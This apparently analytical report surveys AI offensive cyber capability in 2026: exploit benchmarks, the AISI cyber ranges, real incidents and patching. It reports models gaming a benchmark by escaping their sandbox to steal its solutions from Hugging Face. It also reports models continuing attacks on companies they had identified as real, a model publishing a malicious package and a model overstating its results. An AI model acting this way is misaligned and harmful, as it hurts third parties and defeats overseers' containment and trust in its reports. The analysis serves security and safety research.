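| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

Mythos Preview solved about ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6. This gap is much smaller than the one in the Firefox results, and is probably a better guide to exploit-building in general. But even Mythos Preview solved only 17% of the tasks, and the standard defences were switched off in these runs. Success rates fell substantially with the defences on, though the best models still built some exploits.

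The two-hour time limit probably lowered the scores. Mythos Preview's successful attempts took 55 minutes on average and its failed attempts about 112 minutes, so most of the failed ones must have run close to the limit. An attacker can usually wait longer than two hours.

GPT-5.5 cost an average of $35 per task, including the tasks it failed. That works out at about $260 for each working exploit:

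898 × $34.55 / 120 ≈ $259

The same calculation gives about $420 for GPT-5.4 and $1,300 for Opus 4.6. An attacker would not pay to try 898 flaws at random, so the real cost depends on how well the attacker picks them. But a more expensive model can be the cheaper way to get an exploit.

### Behind a perfect score

GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, did much worse on similar tests of building exploits. The table gives the results that OpenAI published at the model's launch. OpenAI's own models were tested with production safeguards off. The second row gives results for the newer version, which OpenAI made from 20 recent flaws.

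| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% | – | 70% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% | – | – |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 22.0% |

The original ExploitBench overstates Astra's ability to exploit known flaws of this kind. Its results suggest that Astra could exploit almost any of them, but the model scored 39% on the recent ones. The original test also hides most of Astra's improvement over Sol because it is saturated. Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as Sol on that test and seven times as high on the new one.

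It is hard to tell how much of the drop from 100% to 39% comes from contamination. The recent flaws may be harder, since OpenAI chose only high-severity ones, all in Chrome's engine, and browser makers keep adding defences. Twenty flaws is also a small sample. The 39% is still better evidence of real skill than the 100%, because memory of published exploits can't easily explain Astra's score on flaws that became public in the three months before its release.

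ExploitGym's flaws are old enough for descriptions of them to have been in models' training data, yet Astra still failed more than half the tasks. Some tasks may have no solution, because many of the flaws came from automatic testing tools that report crashes without showing that anyone could exploit them. OpenAI refers to the "most difficult or impossible tasks" in the test. The highest achievable score is therefore unknown and might be well below 100%.

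OpenAI also had experts test Astra on complete products. The model used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the host computer. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. These results are closer to what a real attacker wants than any benchmark score. But OpenAI describes the assessments as "expert-led", so it is unclear how much the experts steered the work.

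### Why one exploit is rarely enough

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of only one machine. To spread through the network, an AI agent has to keep track of the passwords and access it has gained and detect when a step has failed. For example, if it treats an expired administrator password as valid, every later step that depends on that password will fail.

An agent that can recover from mistakes is much more likely to finish a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If any failure ended the attack, it would succeed only 3% of the time (0.9³²). With a second try at each step, at the same odds, the agent would get past each step 99% of the time and finish the attack 72% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a second try may fail for the same reason as the first, but an agent that recovers from errors can still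 finish attacks that a slightly more skilful agent without that ability almost never would.

How well current models carry out attacks varies between models and from one attempt to the next. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated company networks containing 156 machines and gave six AI systems a starting point in each. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks involved in spreading through a network, and 46.3% when the researchers also gave it hints about which flaws to use. In a separate set of real web applications, where the agents had to break in themselves, it exploited only 16.1% of the flaws.

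The systems often missed less obvious ways in, failed partway through long chains of steps and did much better on some runs than others. In the defended networks, they touched decoys and left signs that could have alerted a defender. They also got past some of those defences and found previously unknown flaws that the researchers hadn't meant to include. The paper concludes that AI systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish, which was a fair judgement in June 2026.

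### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

AISI has the longest series of tests of whole attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in which the agent must copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the route to the database has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and the agent can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that completing the route would take human experts about 20 hours. AISI planted the route, so models that assumed the test was fair knew that a way through existed.

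No model had completed the range before April 2026, when AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to The Decoder. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Since a full takeover takes 32 steps, Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. By that point the agent already controlled a good part of the network, so a company would count many of those failures as serious break-ins.

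The model's performance kept improving as it used more tokens, up to the limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more complete attacks. However, Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI described its targets as "vulnerable networks", and the results do not show that the model could beat a well-defended one.

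A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be chance. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", provides stronger evidence of progress. It simulates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs power stations and factories. The new version solved it in three of ten attempts, and no model had solved it before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

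### Zero Energy

With both ranges solved, AISI needed a harder one. It spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed its design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

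The most important change is that AISI didn't plant a way in. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a "threat-modelled" network, meaning its designers had worked out how someone might attack it and planned the defences accordingly. An agent therefore had to find weaknesses that the designers and reviewers had missed, and there might have been none.

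AISI tested three of OpenAI's models and published the results on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs don't prove that it never fails. A model with an 80% success rate would have about a 7% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But the difference between its results and those of Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, is far too large to be luck.

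GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor and cost about 60% less overall. Both models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour to run, so an attacker could afford to try many companies at once and give up on the difficult ones.

Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used that time, though a typical run took three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some reports compared passing a test with building one when they contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range. AISI has not published how long Zero Energy would take a human; for "The Last Ones", the figure is 20 hours.

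How the models worked surprised AISI as much as how often they succeeded. They treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. On a network with a planted route, an agent can get far by trying well-known methods until one works. Zero Energy's designers had tried to block those methods, so the models had to find new ones.

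AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC reacted similarly in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### What the test left out

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI normally applies to requests for help with hacking, so someone using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could not simply repeat the attack. OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that the company then released the model with tighter safeguards for risky security work. Customers vetted by OpenAI can get a version that refuses less, but the company still monitors how they use it.

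Some evidence suggests that such safeguards have improved. In OpenAI's tests of requests designed to get round its rules on hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. An attack that takes a model hours also gives the safeguards many chances to intervene. But they would offer no protection if someone stole the model's parameters, or if a future open-weight model could carry out the same attacks.

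A more important limitation is that Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff to notice an intruder, cut off a machine or change a password. The models could make mistakes for hours without anyone reacting. An alert security team would have had plenty of time to respond, since the median run lasted 15.4 hours and even the fastest lasted most of a working day. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could stay hidden, or how they would cope if defenders kept cutting off their access.

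Other tests suggest that hiding is a relative weakness. In short exercises run by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. It was much better than Sol at breaking in, but it succeeded in 52% of the exercises on avoiding detection, compared with 51% for Sol. Agents also touched decoys in the Fudan University networks built by Liu, Dai and colleagues, which is further evidence of this weakness. However, many smaller companies have no security team on duty, at least at night or at weekends, so Zero Energy's empty control room is fairly realistic for them.

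AISI also made a mistake in setting up the range that gave the models more initial access to the internal systems than it had intended. They had no passwords but were effectively in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside. The results therefore can't show whether either Astra model could have broken in from outside, and the extra access may have made the rest of the attack easier.

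This weakens the result less than it might seem, because attackers have other ways to get a foothold, such as a phishing email or a stolen password. Security firms often start their own tests from inside a network because they assume that somebody will eventually get in. The team had also spent months securing the network, with expert reviewers, and still accidentally left access open, an error that ordinary companies often make.

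The last limitation is that Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A small network has fewer places where a flaw might be, but there is also less to search and keep track of. Real users would give an attacker people to deceive and everyday activity to hide in, but they might also notice that something was wrong. As AISI says, adding all this could make an attack easier or harder overall.

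### A floor

AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". A model that passes the range can do at least this much, and a harder range or a better scaffold might show that it can do more. AISI thinks these models probably can do more, which is plausible because they solved the range in every completed run and on its first use. AISI also had to raise its forecasts repeatedly during 2026, which is consistent with the shortening doubling times it measured on shorter tasks.

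The result is a lower limit on what GPT-6.2 Astra can do only under the conditions AISI tested, with the model's safeguards off, a foothold inside the network and no active defenders. Its success rate against a defended company could be well below 100%. AISI has so far run only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so the results can't show whether Anthropic's or Google's best models would do as well.

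### Fully hardened targets

Three months earlier, Irregular had reached a less alarming conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. The firm judged that using the model for attacks "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

Irregular tested the models on both whole attacks and individual products. In ten simulated multi-stage operations that required planning, adapting and recovering from failures, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average and Sol 27%. Astra completed nine of the ten at least once. AISI's results also show a large improvement from Sol to Astra in carrying an attack through to the end.

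Astra did well on real products, but not against their strongest defences. It found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and took control of the database's server process. It also exploited a flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. With the sandbox on, Astra would have needed another flaw to get out of it. A third flaw let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages it only had permission to read.

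The firm had sorted its 226 challenges in advance by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Sol solved 14% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. The labels are evidently a rough guide to what is difficult for AI, so this result is less informative than Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets, which describes what the model failed to break into.

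This finding does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement, from the same month, that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser. The two teams used different targets and may have given the model different amounts of time and help. They may also mean different things by "hardened", which has no agreed threshold. Zero Energy is hardened in the sense that its designers followed good practice. That is a lower standard than a leading browser with every defence switched on, which specialists have been attacking and repairing for many years. A network also has many machines and settings that have to work together, so an attacker has more places to look for a mistake than in a single product. The same model could therefore take over Zero Energy every time and still fail against the best-defended software.

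### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

The meaning of "hardened" matters because OpenAI uses the word in its definition of the highest level of cyber risk. The company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI states as follows:

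- In "many hardened real-world critical systems", the model can identify and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" without human intervention.
- Given only a high-level goal, the model can work out and carry through "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only "High", the level below "Critical". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out "Critical" for Astra. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first model to do so. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November.

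OpenAI's reasons in September mostly concerned the first condition. It described a model that could find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The published evidence for this is impressive but incomplete. OpenAI's examples were one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, along with the two zero-days that Astra found during the ExploitBench test. Two products are too few to show that the model can do this across many systems, and Irregular's failure to get it past fully hardened targets also counts against the claim. OpenAI may have more evidence that it can't publish until the flaws are fixed. It also has good reason to be cautious, because rating a dangerous model as safe would be much worse than rating a safe model as dangerous.

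As AISI says, Zero Energy supports the second condition. Given only a general goal and no planted route, the models devised their own methods and took over a network that specialists had tried to secure. Each part of the definition has some support except "end-to-end". An attack that starts from an accidental foothold skips the first stage, getting in, which may be the hardest stage when a company has strong outer defences.

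On the published evidence, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra essentially meet the second condition, apart from that one gap. The case that they meet the first is weaker. AISI plans to start the next version of Zero Energy from two positions, one outside the network and one inside it. A model that succeeds from outside would close the gap.

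## What has happened on real systems

AISI built Zero Energy to be attacked. In 2026, AI agents also broke into systems that real organisations depended on, sometimes by accident during tests and sometimes because criminals or spies used them to do it.

### How much of the work AI did

An "AI attack" can involve AI to different degrees. At the low end, an AI system only gives advice, for example by explaining an error message to a hacker who does everything else. It may help with parts of an attack, as when romance-baiting gangs used ChatGPT to translate and polish their messages. It may do most of the work while people choose the target, approve the important steps and decide what to do with the stolen data. Or it may carry out the whole attack, from looking for a way in to taking the data, with nobody stepping in after the first instruction.

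The table places the main cases on this scale.

| Case | AI's share of the work | Who established the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Four break-ins during tests of Claude, found in July and August 2026 | All | Anthropic, from its own records |
| Break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, July 2026 | All | Hugging Face detected it, and OpenAI identified its own models |
| Break-ins during tests by Meta and Google, 2026 | All, apparently | Meta and Google |
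| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Most | Anthropic, from its own records |
| Attacks using the Artex framework, since August 2026 | Most, in the clearest cases | The FBI, other agencies and security companies |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Unknown | The Commission, though only Politico named the tool |
| Theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, October 2026 | Part, and disputed | Binance and the FBI |

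### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model on ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark. OpenAI had made both less likely to refuse hacking tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). The models looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to 11 July and reports that the models got to the database holding the benchmark's solutions.

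Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model the agent was using. According to Willison, OpenAI said on 21 July that the agent was its own. This is the best-established of the test incidents, because the victim and the company responsible each had their own records.

The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins, involving six runs. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, in a set of runs that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

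All four break-ins happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, the outside testing firm. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected to the real internet.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. The fictional company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It identified the company as real each time but continued the attack.

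Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

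Meta also reported that one of its models had connected to the internet and compromised another organisation's systems, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions. Google said in September that Gemini had breached three companies during a security test. AISI's incident in July differed in that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

### What the test break-ins show

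In most of the summer's cases, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Anthropic's first three incidents involved weak passwords and services that required no login, but no complex vulnerabilities, so they are poor evidence that Claude could break into a well-defended company. The research model also had about 9,000 targets to choose from, and finding one badly protected company among thousands is far easier than breaking into a particular one. But many criminals have the same advantage, because they don't mind which company they rob.

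These incidents do show that the models could keep an attack going on real systems. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, with nobody guiding them. Unlike Zero Energy, real companies have staff who might notice an intruder. But when Anthropic contacted the victims of the first three incidents, the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence of skill, because the models had to get past the isolation that OpenAI had set up. The attack was not well hidden, though, since the victim noticed the break-in.

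The incidents reflect badly on how carefully the companies ran their tests. Anthropic and Irregular missed their mistake for months, though they could have found it by checking whether the test machines could reach the internet. Nobody watched the runs live, and the instructions did not list which systems were off limits. Anthropic called this a "failure of operational security", according to TechSpot. McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the Hugging Face break-in was more a containment problem than a sign of a new kind of attacker, and that Anthropic's incidents offer the same lessons.

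Better containment would have prevented the harm, but the models' behaviour was also a problem. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, since Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model had originally stopped by itself, but it kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

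Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so it is uncertain how they would act on a real network.

The models in these tests ran without the safeguards that protect the public versions. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents, and OpenAI concluded in its technical report on Hugging Face that its production safeguards would have detected the break-in. These are the companies' own assessments. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four Claude incidents, with access to the records and staff.

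Some analysts suspected that the disclosures were partly marketing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes one who joked that Anthropic was boasting of three break-ins to OpenAI's one. A company that sells hacking skill does benefit from appearing highly skilled. But Hugging Face reported its intrusion before OpenAI said anything, and Anthropic's account makes poor marketing because it shows its models using simple methods and its staff missing an obvious mistake.

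### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first well-known campaign in which attackers deliberately had AI do most of the work. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out intrusions. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. BISI, a British think tank, reports about 30 targets, including government agencies, financial institutions, technology firms and chemical manufacturers.

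Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also overstated its results, for example by reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output.

Security researchers questioned this account, partly because Anthropic published no malware samples, network records or other technical data that would let outsiders investigate. Critics also asked why Chinese spies would use an American company's closely watched product when they had Chinese models to choose from, and why they would work so conspicuously.

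The lack of data is the more serious objection. Anthropic could see what the attackers typed and what Claude did in response, so it was in a good position to judge Claude's share of the work. Its claim about who the attackers were is harder to assess because outsiders haven't seen the evidence. The choice of Claude is less puzzling, since an attacker might accept some risk of being caught to use a better coding agent.

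The 80% to 90% figure is the share of the activity that Claude carried out. People made only a few decisions, but these included some of the most important ones, so the attack was still far from running without human direction.

### Artex and similar frameworks

A year later, attackers could use a free framework instead of building such a system themselves. Artex, released in July 2026, uses AI agents to automate several stages of an intrusion. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), criminals and other attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

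That is much faster than GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, probably because the Artex attackers' victims were much easier to break into, rather than because the attackers have better AI. The FBI found that they mostly use cheap Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family. The autumn's attacks are therefore weak evidence of what the strongest models can do, but they show how much damage weaker models can cause once somebody has built a scaffold for them and given it away.

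The victims include South Korean financial institutions, from which attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. Another campaign went through ConnectWise, whose software other firms use to manage and back up computers. According to the FBI's alert, this gave the attackers access to more than 2,250 of those firms' customers. But the copy in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only "attempted sign-ins" at those customers. That wording describes a much smaller incident, because an attempted sign-in may fail.

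Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, according to Greig (2026), *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. Amazon found other groups with links to China using Artex to steal credentials for AI services. The attackers then used the stolen accounts to run the AI that searched for more credentials, so they paid little for computing power.

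The developer withdrew Artex on 8 October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, but copies were already circulating and the framework continued to spread. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 Artex control panels visible on the internet. A later count of every panel seen between June and late November found 8,427, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal, according to the security news site ThreatRoundup. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers, and neither figure measures the number of attacks.

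Google's threat reports also show attackers moving from AI that helps with parts of an attack to AI that does most of it. In early 2025, Google DeepMind found that AI mainly sped up familiar work. By late 2026, Google reported that attackers had used another framework, Cairn, in intrusions at American aerospace companies. Google also reported that Cairn could start from a target's internet address and go on to achieve the attacker's goal (as described by Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

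Other governments reported similar cases. Switzerland confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped carry out the intrusion. An Italian agency described a system of six agents, one of which assigned tasks to the others and reviewed their work, according to Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*. The agency said the agents worked in parallel without human help and compromised large numbers of systems within hours.

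In most of these attacks, people still choose the targets and supervise the agents, and many don't yet know how to run the tools well. Ian Gray of the security firm Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free so they could learn. He expects the bigger change to come when somebody sells the whole thing as a service, as happened with ransomware.

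### The European Commission

The European Commission detected a cyberattack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it on 19 November, after Politico reported it. A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but didn't name the tool. According to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), Politico reported that CERT-EU had identified the tool as Artex.

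The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. Some of that disruption occurred because the Commission took several services offline to protect them. The Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand. The investigation was still open in November, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) described the full damage as unclear.

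AI's part in the attack is equally unclear. "AI-generated" suggests that AI did most of the work, but the Commission hasn't explained what the agents did and what people did. If the attackers used Artex, much of the intrusion was probably automated, but they could also have used it only to find a way in and then continued by hand.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held fake job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

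The dispute is over how much the AI mattered. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the only new element in the theft was the hijacked tool, which was Binance's own, because the thieves could have done everything else without AI. On his account, the thieves were patient people who deceived other people and turned a tool the company had installed against it, so it would be misleading to call the theft the work of an AI attacker.

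Binance's investigation is the main source for what happened, but Segal's distinction is still useful because an attack on the victim's AI doesn't fit well on a scale that measures how much of the attacker's work AI did. The FBI has since warned companies about this kind of risk. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) advises that any internal AI system that reads outside material, such as emails or invoices, should be unable to make payments without a person's approval.

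### How the official picture changed

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence within months. By late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Experts still hadn't seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws vendors were finding.

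Three weeks later, the NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some caused downtime, while others gave attackers a foothold for later activity, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

These statements conflict less than they appear to. The earlier ones compared attacks with the large number of newly discovered flaws, whereas the November report concerned attacks that used AI, whatever flaw they exploited. AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply from a low level without much effect on the total number of attacks. Victims also need time to notice an attack, report it and find out how it happened, so an increase that began in September might not have been visible until November.

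The NCSC found that the attackers used no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's view that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The American agency CISA reached the same conclusion a week later in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which reports the same methods and targeted flaws, but more victims and greater speed.

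There may already be an exception. Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had used Cairn to breach several universities in Asia and had allegedly found a zero-day in the process. One uncertain case doesn't change the general pattern, but it would be surprising if attackers never used an ability that AI has shown so often in tests.

The NCSC also observed that the frameworks try so many things so quickly that a company watching its network can easily detect them. This fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. But detection only helps if someone reacts in time, and the FBI points out that the speed of these attacks leaves defenders little time to do so. The NCSC also warns that future frameworks may be harder to detect if their makers put more effort into stealth.

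By early December, US agencies were describing the change in stronger terms. CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure, but declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. The FBI called Artex one example of "a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. Its notice uses the term "super intelligence" because that is now US agencies' label for AI, as Constantin (2026) explains in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, so the term doesn't indicate how capable the attackers' models are.

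The best available numbers come from firms that help companies recover from attacks. According to Greig, they told Reuters that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. The increase covers breaches of every kind, and the firms didn't measure how much of it AI caused. Otto reports that recent breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the College Board have been linked to these frameworks. Many other American agencies disclosed breaches at about the same time, but AI may not have been behind all of them.

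Horne's forecast therefore looks well founded, but it is hard to test because he gave no number. The NCSC's longer-range forecasts are more specific. The agency considers it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, and it expects China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their operations by then, according to Martin.

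### Attacks that nobody counts

Official figures miss victims who don't report an attack, often because they don't know about it. The two companies broken into by Anthropic's AI learned of it only because Anthropic told them in July, which a criminal would not have done. Other victims know but don't say so. The Commission took four weeks to confirm its incident, and did so only after a news report. It argued that publicising its defences could have made them less effective, which is reasonable, but companies may also fear for their reputation or share price. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has said the bureau wants to "streamline reporting" of possible intrusions (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

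An investigator may also find an attack without finding evidence that the attacker used AI. A phishing email or malware usually looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and advice from a chatbot leaves nothing on the victim's network. In 2025, Anthropic could search its own records, but nobody has such records for an open-weight model. The attackers behind the Artex campaigns mostly prefer models from families that include open-weight versions.

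The known cases are therefore likely to be a skewed sample. Investigators most easily recognise agents that send bursts of requests or leave the name of their framework behind, so an attacker who used AI discreetly would be missing. This makes the NCSC's finding about noise less reassuring, because it describes only the attacks the agency could identify. The same problem affects its finding about old weaknesses, since an attack through an unknown flaw is harder to detect and explain.

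Investigators may also overcount attacks that use AI. If they expect to find it, they may see it in any fast or persistent attack, even though ordinary software has scanned the internet automatically for decades. A company that has neglected its security may also prefer to say that AI made an attack impossible to stop than to admit that it failed to change a password. To produce better counts, investigators would need to record both whether the attackers used AI and what it did in each case.

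## Repair: whether fixing keeps up with finding

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but most of the later work still depends on people.

### From a finding to a safe system

After a flaw is found, someone has to check that it is real and judge how serious it is (triage). The finder then tells the software's maintainers privately, so that attackers don't hear of it first. The maintainers write a fix, test it and release a new version, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. According to Anthropic, finders conventionally publish the details 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner.

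A recent flaw in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, took about two years to go through these steps. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs in 2024, but nobody could show that an attacker could use the flaw. Every possible fix also had drawbacks, such as requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team made decisions by consensus, and the work stalled repeatedly.

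On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that an outsider could use the flaw to run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day. The foundation made the fix its top priority and several people worked on it full time, but it still took ten weeks. PHP released it on 21 October, along with a fix for a related flaw.

Large web hosts received fixes for two critical PHP flaws early, in confidence. But Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the public release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). On release day, some operators had to work out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the expected wave of mass hacking didn't come, but that many servers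 remained unpatched. A month later, PHP fixed seven more critical problems, one of them left over from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

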